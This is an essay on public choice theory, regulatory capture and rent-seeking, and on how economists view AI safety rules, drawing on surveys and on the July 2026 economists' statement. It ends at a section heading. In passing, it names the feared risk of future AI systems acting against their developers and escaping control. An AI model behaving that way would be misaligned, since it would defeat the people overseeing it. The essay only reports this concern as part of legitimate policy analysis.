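# Public choice, government failure and economists' views of AI safety regulation

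## Public choice theory and the idea of government failure

Public choice is the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people pursuing their own interests. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did the most to found it in the 1950s and 1960s, and much of the current debate among economists about AI safety regulation draws on their ideas. Many economists who write for the public expect large companies to shape such rules to their own advantage, officials to write them without understanding the technology, or politicians to use them for other purposes. Any of these could produce a government failure, in which public intervention makes matters worse than leaving them alone, or its costs exceed its benefits.

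Whether an AI rule is worth having depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm it would prevent if it worked. Public choice theory deals mostly with the likelihood of failure, so the main question for economists who rely on it is whether they also weigh the size of the danger.

The dangers at issue are rare but very large. Advocates of safety rules fear that AI models will help people carry out cyberattacks on essential services or make biological weapons, and that future systems will act against their developers' intentions and be impossible to stop. Some who distrust regulators share part of this concern. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator but accepts that software can be copied without limit, so one harmful use can quickly become many, and that researchers do not fully understand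 how to control the systems they build. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cite the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives ranked the most extreme risk, human extinction, with pandemics and nuclear war.

### The market-failure case for a rule

A market failure occurs when private exchange leaves people worse off than they could be. The usual cause in safety questions is an externality, a harm or benefit to someone outside the transaction.

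Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has a new model that could help a criminal shut down hospital networks. If that happens, the developer will lose some customers and perhaps pay some damages, but hospitals and patients will bear the rest of the harm. Suppose also that another round of testing would cost $10 million and cut the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) by $50 million, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the developer. A developer that considers only its own finances will skip the test, since it would be paying $10 million to save $5 million. That decision leaves society as a whole $40 million worse off on average. The gap between the developer's losses and society's grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

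Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, gives the general condition. Output of a good is efficient when

marginal cost = v + Σe

where v is what the buyer will pay for one more unit and Σe is the sum of that unit's effects, good or bad, on everybody else. A market takes account of v and leaves out Σe. Where the outside effects are harmful the sum is negative, and the market produces too much of the good, or produces it too carelessly. Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, also counts poor information among the sources of market failure, and that applies here as well: a developer usually knows more about its model's faults than its customers do.

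The textbook remedy is a tax, subsidy or regulation that makes the developer act as if it bore the whole cost. In the example, a law requiring the test would be enough.

### Officials and lobbies

Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) analyses political decisions on the assumption that people pursue their own interests when they vote or hold office, as they do when they buy and sell. A legislator wants to be re-elected. The head of an agency may want a larger budget, or may want above all to avoid blame. Because such people write and apply the law, it can differ from the textbook version even if none of them is corrupt.

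Buchanan regarded this as the missing half of economics. In a 1979 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2017), he described public choice as a "theory of government failure" fully comparable to the existing theory of market failure. He summarized the school as "politics without romance", but said in a 2004 interview with Steelman that this left out the need for an argument that politics is worthwhile, as a kind of exchange from which citizens gain. Michael Munger, in a 2026 essay for the economics website Econlib, likewise describes Buchanan's purpose as a search for rules under which people can secure mutual gains from collective action. Buchanan was asking which political arrangements work, and he left open the possibility that some do.

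Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. For example, a rule might cost each of 200 million people one dollar a year and give ten firms $20 million each. Few citizens would fight over a dollar, especially when each can hope that somebody else will do the work, but each firm would hire a lobbyist. The firms may therefore win even if the rule does more harm than good overall. George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates, rests on the same imbalance.

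Olson's logic predicts too little AI safety regulation as readily as it predicts regulation that favours incumbents, so it gives no general presumption against safety rules. The benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread thinly over the whole public, while the cost of complying with a strict rule falls on a handful of frontier developers. As a small group with much at stake, they have strong reason to block or weaken the rule. Which prediction applies depends on who would gain from the particular rule and who would pay for it.

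### Rent-seeking

Rent-seeking means spending effort to obtain privileges from government instead of producing something of value. The idea arose from estimates, made in the 1950s and 1960s, of what monopoly cost the American economy. Two of them came to 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national product, which seemed far too small for a practice that economists had denounced for decades. The standard calculation counted only the sales lost through higher prices and treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers, with no loss to society.

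Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, retells the argument he published in 1967. A firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by driving out its rivals would be willing to spend $99 to do so. Its accounts would then show a profit of only $1, so the monopoly would look harmless, even though the $99 went into winning the monopoly and produced nothing. Tullock was most concerned with spending to win government protection, such as a tariff. He compared it to theft. The theft itself only transfers property, but the thief's preparations and the owner's precautions use up resources. Three journals rejected his article, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that it was already well known.

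Anne Krueger reached the same theory independently and named it rent-seeking. Her 1974 paper, *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, examined countries that limited imports by licence. Licences are worth money, so firms compete for them in whatever way the system rewards. If officials allot licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms may build plant they do not need in order to get more licences. If officials divide the licences among all applicants, too many small importers enter the trade. If officials decide case by case, firms make trips to the capital, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes, and people then compete for the government posts that attract the bribes.

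Krueger put the value of such privileges at 7.3 per cent of national income in India in 1964, about 70 per cent of it from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she put the value of import licences alone at about 15 per cent of national product. She called both estimates rough. They measure what the privileges were worth, which equals the waste only if competitors spend that much trying to obtain them. Krueger thought the degree of competition difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe directly. Her figures are strong evidence that discretionary licensing can be very expensive. But they come from economies in which the state controlled imports, credit and the sale of steel and cement, so they are little help in estimating what a safety requirement would cost in an economy without such controls.

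### Comparing real institutions with real ones

In a 1969 article, Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which people find a gap between an actual market and an ideal outcome and conclude from the gap alone that the market is inefficient and government should step in. He argued that the proper comparison is between arrangements that could really exist, all of them flawed. The article was aimed at his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage, in which Demsetz lists three errors that the approach leads to: assuming that the grass is greener on the other side, that lunch can be free, or that people could be different from what they are.

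Sceptics of regulation have continued to circulate the article. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Eric Crampton reprinted it in a 2002 collection, as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) records.

Demsetz's rule applies to opponents of regulation as well as supporters. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of breaking it himself in a paper on private property published two years before his attack on Arrow. Cole says the paper examined one institution while claiming to compare several. The corresponding mistake in the AI debate would be to compare a slow and ill-informed agency with an imaginary market in which courts, insurers and reputations already make developers pay for the harm they cause. In the hospital example, an opponent of the testing law has to take into account that the developer will actually skip the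 test without it.

Wolf's theory is the most systematic attempt at the comparison. He starts from the premise that market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify public intervention, because the intervention may fail too. He argues that certain failures are predictable from the features of government bodies. Their output is hard to measure, they usually have no competitor or profit-and-loss account, and no reliable mechanism closes them down when they do badly. Politicians often earn credit for publicising a problem and passing a law, and have less reason to care how the law works ten years later.

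Wolf derives four kinds of failure from this. The first is "internalities", internal goals that an agency adopts because it cannot measure its real product. An agency may come to judge itself by the size of its budget or by how advanced its equipment is. On Wolf's account, the American armed services took five years longer than necessary to field a very effective gunship in Vietnam, largely because it was a converted propeller-driven cargo plane and looked like a step backwards. The second is costs that are higher than necessary and tend to rise. The third is side effects in distant places. When the US Environmental Protection Agency set noise standards for aircraft, nobody foresaw that they would lead to a quarrel with Britain and France over Concorde. The fourth is inequality of power, which public programmes create by giving some people the authority to decide on other people's requests.

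An AI safety agency would fit parts of this description closely. Nobody can count the disasters it prevents, so it might come to measure itself by the number of documents it reviews. Wolf notes that the better military deterrence works, the less seriously people take the danger, and the weaker the incentive to keep performing well. The same problem seems to apply to an AI safety agency.

Most of Wolf's evidence is anecdotal, as he partly concedes. The few empirical studies he could cite on costs compared public with private fire protection and refuse collection, which are quite different from writing safety rules. He writes that whether government failure exceeds market failure is in general "indeterminate", and that the direction of either kind of failure is much easier to predict than its size.

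### What a general expectation can say about one rule

People in this debate often conflate the claims that regulators may fail, that they usually fail, and that a particular rule now before a legislature will fail. Buchanan, Olson, Tullock and Wolf give good reasons to accept that regulators may fail. Showing that they usually do requires a count of cases, or at least a fair sample, and showing that a particular rule will fail requires facts about that rule.

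Writers easily move from one of these claims to another. In a 2024 Econlib column, Pierre Lemieux starts with the sound point that officials are ordinary people with ordinary motives, then states that government failures are "generally worse" for most individuals than market failures. The column offers no evidence for this. The Advocates, a libertarian group, judges the whole American regulatory apparatus on the basis of Buchanan's theory and a few disputes, such as the one over net neutrality. Conversable Economist is more cautious in its reading of Demsetz, saying that his argument does not show that all policies have poor effects and that pointing to a market failure should start a discussion of real institutions.

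Carvão and colleagues define regulatory failure as missing the stated objective or producing net social harm. By this definition, a rule that aims to prevent every serious incident but prevents only half of them has failed, even though it may have done much more good than harm.

The claim that regulators usually fail can properly serve as a prior, which here means an estimate of how likely a new safety rule is to fail, made before looking at the rule itself. Evidence about the rule should then change the estimate, and the better that evidence distinguishes failures from successes, the larger the change should be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 of 100 earlier safety rules failed. Someone who knows nothing else should put the next rule's chance of failure at 70 per cent. Now suppose that the next rule has an expiry date, as did 14 of the 70 failures and 18 of the 30 successes. Of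 those 32 earlier rules, 14 failed, so the estimate drops to 44 per cent. If failures and successes had been equally likely to have expiry dates, the estimate would have stayed at 70 per cent.

A sceptic who still says 70 per cent after learning of the expiry date is no longer reasoning from evidence, and neither is an enthusiast who never asked about the earlier rules. Deciding which earlier rules to count is harder. Import licensing in India and a law that requires companies to report accidents are both regulation, but a prior based on one may be a poor guide to the other.

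### The kinds of AI safety rule

For that reason it matters which AI rule is under discussion. Proposals fall into five main kinds, from the lightest to the heaviest:

- Disclosure: a developer must publish information about its models, such as the results of safety tests and its plans for managing risk.
- Incident reporting: a developer must tell a public body when something has gone seriously wrong, or nearly has.
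- Audits: outsiders check whether a developer does what it claims or what a standard requires.
- Approval before release, or approval regulation: a developer may not release a model until a government body has examined test results and permitted it.
- A pause: developers must stop training or releasing models above some level of capability, for a fixed time or until they meet some condition.

A government can test AI models before release without requiring developers to get its approval. Ball, for instance, lists giving models to government for national-security testing among possible safeguards, alongside public disclosure. An official who can only test a model has much less power than one who can also forbid its release.

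Krueger's analysis applies most directly to approval. Permission to release is valuable, much as an import licence is, and a company can gain by getting it early or when a rival has to wait. Disclosure offers no similar gain. It is more likely to fail in the way Wolf describes under redundant costs, with companies producing documents that nobody uses. Incident reporting carries the same risk, and also the risk that an agency counts reports but neglects their contents. Audits fall between approval and these two, because the power to decide which auditors qualify is worth lobbying over. All five policies depend on officials or auditors understanding what they read, so Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem is also relevant. Hayek argued that a central authority cannot gather the dispersed information it would need to direct an activity well.

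A complete pause would leave no permits to compete for, but any exemption from it would be very valuable. A pause could also be hard to lift, since Wolf points out that there is no reliable way to end public programmes. Companies might move their work to a country without a pause, and Carvão and colleagues describe this response to heavy regulation in general terms. By Olson's reasoning, a pause should be hard to enact in the first place, because it would hurt every frontier developer at once.

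The lighter rules give officials less power to misuse, but they also do less to stop a dangerous release. A developer that must publish its test results can publish alarming ones and release the model anyway. Of the five rules, only approval and a pause would by themselves keep the model in the hospital example off the market, and these two also give officials the most power.

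## Which economists distrust AI regulation, and how typical they are

Economists who expect AI rules to fail are easy to find, because many of them write blogs, newsletters and columns, but it is harder to tell how many of their colleagues agree. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed a public statement on AI, and a few well-known ones refused. Safety was only a small part of the episode, which limits its value as a test of opinion in the profession.

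### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Four economists organised the statement and released it on 13 July 2026: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (then on leave at the AI company Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. More than 200 people had signed it, 16 of them Nobel laureates, according to the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported later that week that the total was approaching 2,000.

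The text consists of three short points. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should study the economics of such AI without delay, and create incentives, safeguards and institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

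People who rarely agree signed it. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that they included Paul Krugman on the left, the historian Niall Ferguson on the right, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tyler Cowen and his George Mason colleague Alex Tabarrok, two of the best-known free-market economists writing for the public, also signed.

Their signatures surprised some of their usual allies. In *This is something*, the economist David Henderson accepts the first two points but objects to the word "steer", which sounds to him like government control. He was somewhat disappointed in Cowen and more so in Tabarrok, whom he considers more free-market.

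Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, declined to sign because the text recommends no particular policy, so his name might later be attached to proposals he had never seen. He also thinks steering technology is practically impossible, since inventors cannot tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or make them more productive.

Andrew McAfee has worked with Brynjolfsson for 15 years. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to "upstream governance", meaning new controls set up before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. He published an edited version of the statement that asks for the ability to respond quickly to problems instead. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution complained on X that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing.

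All four objectors accept that AI may have very large effects, but they doubt that policymakers could improve the outcome by acting early. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, believes they could. He wrote that he helped revise the text before signing it, and that steering AI must be a top priority because the industry's current aim amounts to displacing people from meaningful work.

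This is mainly an argument about jobs. Job loss is the only risk the statement names, and its three points don't cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape control. Someone could therefore sign it and oppose every kind of safety licensing, or refuse to sign and want strong safety rules. Cowen has argued against slowing AI down since at least 2023, and nothing in the statement required him to change his mind. Smith argues for doing nothing only on the economic side. He calls AI "a very severe security threat" and wants action on it.

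Smith's exemption is consistent with his reasons. An official would have to foresee how thousands of businesses will use a model to predict its effect on employment. Testing whether the same model can help somebody break into a hospital's computers is also difficult, but it means examining a model that already exists. The other objections are broader. McAfee's argument that it is a mistake to set up controls before the effects of AI are known applies to approval regulation as much as to steering the labour market.

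Several commentators thought the statement too mild for a signature to mean much. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, asked what academic economist would disagree with it. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong republished Smith's essay with his own comments as *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). He shared Smith's suspicion that the vague wording served some faction's agenda, but added that he might have signed if asked.

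If a statement is so mild that almost any economist could sign it, the signatures are weak evidence of who trusts regulators. A refusal is more informative, because someone who won't sign such a mild statement probably objects strongly to something in it. But a few refusals by well-known writers don't show how common the objection is, so a survey is needed to measure that.

### How economists view existing safety regulation

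*Economists' policy views and voting* (Klein and Stern, 2006) reports the most useful survey for this purpose, though it is old. In March and April 2003, Klein and Stern wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen American members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for economists in the United States. They received 264 usable replies, a response rate of 26.6 per cent. More than four in five respondents held a doctorate. Respondents rated 18 kinds of government activity on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition.

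| Policy | Support | Mixed feelings | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and water rules (Environmental Protection Agency) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Workplace safety rules (Occupational Safety and Health Administration) | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Regulation of medicines (Food and Drug Administration) | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Minimum wage laws | 47% | 14% | 38% |
| Government ownership of industrial enterprises | 9% | 14% | 77% |
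| Tariffs to protect American industry | 5% | 8% | 87% |

Most of these economists supported safety regulation, but they did not favour government action in general. They opposed tariffs and state-owned industry, two policies that the theory of rent-seeking fits well, by huge margins. Nearly half of the respondents strongly supported the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) control of medicines. This result is the most relevant to AI because the FDA practises approval regulation.

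About three-quarters of the economists who received the questionnaire did not return it, and they may have been more hostile to regulation than those who did. But only 37 of the 264 respondents opposed FDA regulation, so opponents would be a majority of the original 1,000 only if more than 60 per cent of non-respondents were also opposed. Klein and Stern also say that only about 55 per cent of academic economists belonged to the AEA, and that its membership may lean left of the profession.

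Klein and Stern also caution that economists who study the FDA and publish a judgment on it clearly favour loosening its control, so the average economist may not know the research. Specialists do deserve more weight than people answering a questionnaire outside their field. But Klein and Stern's evidence is a collection of quotations that Klein compiled with Tabarrok, himself a critic of the agency. It includes only economists who chose to publish a verdict, and those who thought the FDA was doing a reasonable job had less reason to write about it.

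*Is There a Free-Market Economist in the House?* (Klein and Stern 2007), a second paper from the same survey, estimates that about 8 per cent of AEA members support free-market principles and fewer than 3 per cent support them strongly. This probably understates the number, because supporters had to average at least 4 out of 5 across all 18 questions, which amounts to mild opposition to everything from gun control to monetary policy. A free-market writer for Econlib complained that he might not qualify himself, depending on his mood. The 11 to 14 per cent in the table is a better estimate of outright opposition to safety regulation.

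Free-market economists have used these results. Marginal Revolution (2007), Cowen and Tabarrok's blog, cited them against the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, who had described a "faith" among mainstream economists that more markets are always good and government regulation always bad. Economists are nonetheless more sceptical of regulation than the public. Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, observes in Bet On It's *FDA* that most economists support the agency as it is, while most of the public wants more safety regulation. Klein and Stern also surveyed five other fields, and economists had the lowest ratio of Democratic to Republican voters, about 2.5 to 1, compared with nearly 16 to 1 among anthropologists and sociologists. An economist who doubts a new rule may therefore seem extreme to a sociologist but ordinary to other economists.

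The survey is more than twenty years old, but economists show little sign of having moved towards free-market views since. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compared AEA surveys over four decades and found growing agreement on several subjects, including support for government policies that reduce income inequality and concern about climate change. This is only indirect evidence, because neither subject is safety regulation.

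Economists who specialise in public choice are more suspicious of government, though less uniformly than their reputation suggests. Jac Heckelman and Robert Whaples polled members of the Public Choice Society, the field's scholarly association, and 29.6 per cent responded (Marginal Revolution, *What do public choice economists believe?*, 2003). Of those, about 64 per cent agreed that government does more to protect and create monopoly power than to prevent it, and 66 per cent that officials try to maximise their budgets. Only 51 per cent agreed that rent-seeking drives most government programmes.

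Even the claim about budgets had lost support among people sympathetic to the school. The post calls it the biggest mistake on the list, because Congress and the President monitor agencies and reward or punish them for other things. The post adds that William Niskanen, who proposed the theory, had apparently moved away from it.

Whaples and Heckelman (2005), in *Public Choice Economics*, compared public choice scholars with other economists and with political scientists on 35 propositions. Seventy per cent of public choice economists said that markets achieve efficient outcomes when transactions cost nothing, compared with 57 per cent of economists more broadly and 22 per cent of political scientists. By this measure, public choice economists are much closer to other economists than to political scientists. However, the question concerns an ideal market, so the answers are only loosely related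 to people's views of any actual regulator.

None of these polls measures the prior directly. An economist could expect half of all new safety rules to fail and still support the FDA, if the rules that work prevent enough harm.

### What economists have said about AI rules

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school, which regularly polls panels of prominent economists, most of them at leading universities. In mid-2024 it asked its American panel whether potential harms from AI are better assessed by putting products on the market than by trying to slow research and implementation. After weighting the answers by each panellist's stated confidence, the Center reported that 24 per cent agreed, 36 per cent disagreed and 40 per cent were uncertain.

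The European panel considered the reverse claim, that slowing the use and implementation of AI would be the more effective way to assess harm. Of the weighted vote, 29 per cent agreed, 35 per cent disagreed and 37 per cent were uncertain. "Uncertain" was the most common answer in both panels. The Americans leaned against waiting for the market to reveal the harm and the Europeans against slowing AI down, but wording may explain some of this difference, since each panel tended to reject the claim it was shown.

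The margin was thin in the individual American answers to the Clark Center's *Regulating AI*. Eleven panellists disagreed, eight agreed, 17 were uncertain and two had no opinion. Oliver Hart of Harvard, who disagreed, saw no reason to think the market would protect people from AI's harms and wanted a mixture of better corporate governance and regulation. David Autor of MIT wrote that some dangerous products need assessment before release. William Nordhaus of Yale rejected both alternatives in the question and asked for oversight. On the other side, Steven Kaplan of Chicago expected experimentation to continue whatever regulators did.

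Ten American and ten European panellists added comments to these two questions, and none predicted that AI companies would capture the regulator. The most common practical worry on both panels was that no country can slow AI on its own. Robert Shimer of Chicago feared that if the United States held back, researchers elsewhere would develop the leading systems, with potentially greater harm. Lubos Pastor, also of Chicago, told the Clark Center that those who slow down will soon lag behind.

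Only Christian Leuz, a third Chicago economist, mentioned lobbying, and he drew the opposite of the usual public choice conclusion. He wrote that slowing AI would become even harder once the companies were making huge profits and had lobbying power, and he wanted some rules. Olson's logic supports this conclusion. The comments were brief and optional, so the economists may hold views on capture that they did not mention. But if fear of capture dominated economists' thinking about AI as it dominates some blogs, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

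The question was a flawed test of opinion on safety rules because it offered a choice between the market and a slowdown. Most proposed rules, such as incident reporting or audits, would slow AI very little. The question is also more than two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute working paper (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), reports a more recent survey that covers economic policy. From October 2025 to February 2026, researchers questioned 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining for workers. The public also supported broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The experts' preference for narrow measures fits the general view that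 economists are more cautious about intervention than the public. But someone who prefers retraining to a job guarantee could either support or oppose requiring AI developers to pass a safety test.

### Whether training explains the distrust

Economists' scepticism may come from their education. Introductory courses spend a good deal of time on markets that work well, which may leave students with too favourable a view of them. The scepticism may instead reflect selection, with people who already like markets choosing to study economics. Girardi points out in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that simply comparing economics students with others cannot separate the two explanations.

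Fischer, Kauder and colleagues (2016) tried to separate self-selection from training with a large German survey of students in eight fields. By graduation, economics students were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to agree with free-market positions than in their first year. Economics was the only field with a clear effect in this direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Does the Field of Study Influence Students' Political Attitudes?*, attributes most of the differences between fields to self-selection, but treats economics as a notable exception where both matter. The survey was a pseudo-panel, which compares groups of students at different stages instead of following the same individuals. So if students who dislike markets drop out of economics, the remaining group looks more favourable to markets even though nobody has changed their mind.

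Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a much larger American sample. Using surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 colleges, they found that studying economics or business moved students to the right, compared with studying natural science. The shift was in their views on economic questions such as taxation and healthcare. The humanities and other social sciences moved students to the left, mainly on cultural questions.

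Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues found much less. They studied four intermediate microeconomics courses with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in students who take a course with the change over the same period in similar students who do not. None of the courses, whatever its content, had a discernible effect on students' self-interest. The courses also had little effect on policy opinions, except that they may have made students somewhat less opposed to highly restrictive immigration policies, which is a shift away from free-market views.

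These findings can be reconciled, because an effect that builds up over a whole degree might not show in a single course. A course lasts only a few months, and students who reach an intermediate one have usually studied some economics already. Given the larger studies, an economics education probably has some influence on students' views of taxes and markets, though Fischer and colleagues' estimate suggests it is modest.

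Training in economics cannot explain much of the disagreement among economists, however, because both sides have had it. Most of the people who told Klein and Stern that they supported the FDA held doctorates in economics, as did Hart, Autor and the other panellists who doubted that the market would deal with AI's harms. More specialised training might have a stronger effect, since a student who spends years working with public choice scholars learns many examples of failed regulation and may come to expect failure everywhere. But such students choose their teachers, and people may join the Public Choice Society because they already distrust government. The difference between its members and other economists could therefore come from their training or from the views they held beforehand.

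### Employers and writers outside the profession

Many of the prominent sceptics work at institutions that generally favour free markets. The best known are the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the Cato Institute in Washington and the Hoover Institution at Stanford, where Cochrane and Henderson are both fellows. Such institutions may influence what their scholars think, but they also hire people whose work they already like, so affiliation alone does not show whether a scholar's scepticism came before the job.

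The signatures on the July 2026 statement show that an economist's employer doesn't reliably predict their opinion. Cowen and Tabarrok both have long-standing positions at Mercatus, and both signed. McAfee and Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which advises organisations on how AI is changing them, so they share a commercial interest in the subject, but they took opposite sides. Anyone who discounts Cochrane's objection because he works at Hoover should also discount the signatures of the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

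Employers probably affect which economists the public hears from. University departments reward economists for publishing in academic journals, while policy institutes pay them to write for newspapers and legislators. If support for free markets is more common among those institutes than in the profession, the economists the public reads will be more sceptical of regulation than economists in general. That could partly explain why economists have a reputation for supporting free markets when most of them support a good deal of intervention, a question Klein and Stern raised.

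Some of the most influential people who use public choice arguments about AI are not academic economists. Dean Ball is a policy writer and former Mercatus research fellow who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spent more than a decade at Mercatus and wrote a book titled *Permissionless Innovation*. McAfee uses the same phrase in his objection to the July statement. Surveys of AEA members do not cover people like Ball and Thierer, who can affect legislation without persuading economists.

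## Regulatory capture: will safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

Writers who warn of regulatory capture in AI usually mean that the largest developers welcome costly safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Political scientists also use the term when those same companies keep the rules too weak to constrain them. The two predictions need separate evidence and call for different remedies. A legislature that fears shutting out small firms should exempt them or require less, while one that fears weak rules should require more.

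### How an industry acquires regulation

The classic account is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. His central claim is that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Readers have identified the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

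According to Stigler, a government can help an industry by paying it a subsidy, keeping new firms out, holding back substitutes for its product, or fixing prices. The drawback of a subsidy is that new firms will enter and claim a share. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. Stigler therefore expects any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

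Voters put up with this partly because, as Olson argued, each of them loses too little from any one favour to fight it. They also elect representatives who decide many issues, so they rarely vote on a single favour. A politician needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten organised groups working to elect somebody else.

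Stigler tested the theory on two sets of state laws. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states with more trucks on farms, longer rail hauls and better roads. This was the pattern he expected if farmers, railways and the general public each pushed for their own interests. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. His other test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave the theory much weaker support. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and Stigler wrote that the results were not robust.

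That is weak support for a claim about regulation in general. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that there is overwhelming evidence that private interests distort government action, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix. In addition, most of Stigler's examples are quotas, licences, subsidies and price controls. Like Krueger's import licences, these are more relevant to approval regulation than to disclosure rules.

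Stigler's own figures include a case where regulation favoured small firms, contrary to the usual fear. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He thought this was typical of regulated industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. AI bills that exempt small companies favour them in a similar way.

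### Why politicians do not serve one industry alone

Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into mathematical form and changed its conclusion. The politician in his model wants the largest possible majority:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

N is the number of voters and n is the number who gain from a regulation. The probability that a gainer supports the politician is f, and the probability that anybody else opposes the politician is h. A larger gain per person raises f. The money for those gains comes from what amounts to a tax at rate t on everybody else, for instance through higher prices, and a higher tax raises h. The politician's best choice of tax satisfies

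B + t·B′ = h′ / f′

B is the part of each loser's wealth that the tax can reach. B′, the change in B as the tax rises, is negative because people buy less of a good when its price rises. On the right, h′ is the extra opposition from a slightly higher tax and f′ is the extra support from a slightly larger gain.

The left side of the equation is the extra revenue from raising the tax a little. An industry that could set the tax itself would raise it until this fell to zero. The politician stops earlier, because opposition makes the right side positive. Suppose B is 100 − t, so that a tax of t raises t(100 − t) from each loser. The industry would choose a tax of 50, which raises 2,500. If the ratio on the right is 20, the politician chooses a tax of 40, which raises 2,400.

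Even an industry that receives all the gains from a regulation gets less than it would from a well-run private cartel. Politicians also have reason to divide groups, perhaps by giving some consumers a lower price or making some producers pay. Peltzman concludes that a regulator will not generally serve just one economic interest.

A legislator who wanted to shelter the largest AI developers would lose support among start-ups, their investors and the businesses that buy cheap AI models from them. Peltzman's model suggests that the developers would get some shelter, but less than they wanted. It cannot show whether a safety rule is worth having, because it treats regulation as a transfer of wealth and rules out net gains, such as preventing a disaster.

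### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler and Peltzman say little about people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* added them to the theory in 1983. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules.

His explanation takes its name from American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The moral case lets politicians reward the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the public, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

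Yandle applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024). In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI systems. Microsoft's president also argued for licensing, and Google recommended regulation. Yandle grants that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic", but points out that licensing would also let OpenAI help set the standards for everyone else.

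The R Street Institute makes the same argument about later bills, with AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that the developers are motivated by competition, since new models have matched theirs and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies under this pressure may want the state to raise their rivals' costs. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) reaches a similar view from Olson's theory, and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

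These are arguments about motive. R Street gives no example of a developer that lobbied for one of the state bills it criticises. A motive makes capture more likely, but there are now several years of evidence about what the companies have supported and opposed.

### Fixed costs, exemptions and the European privacy law

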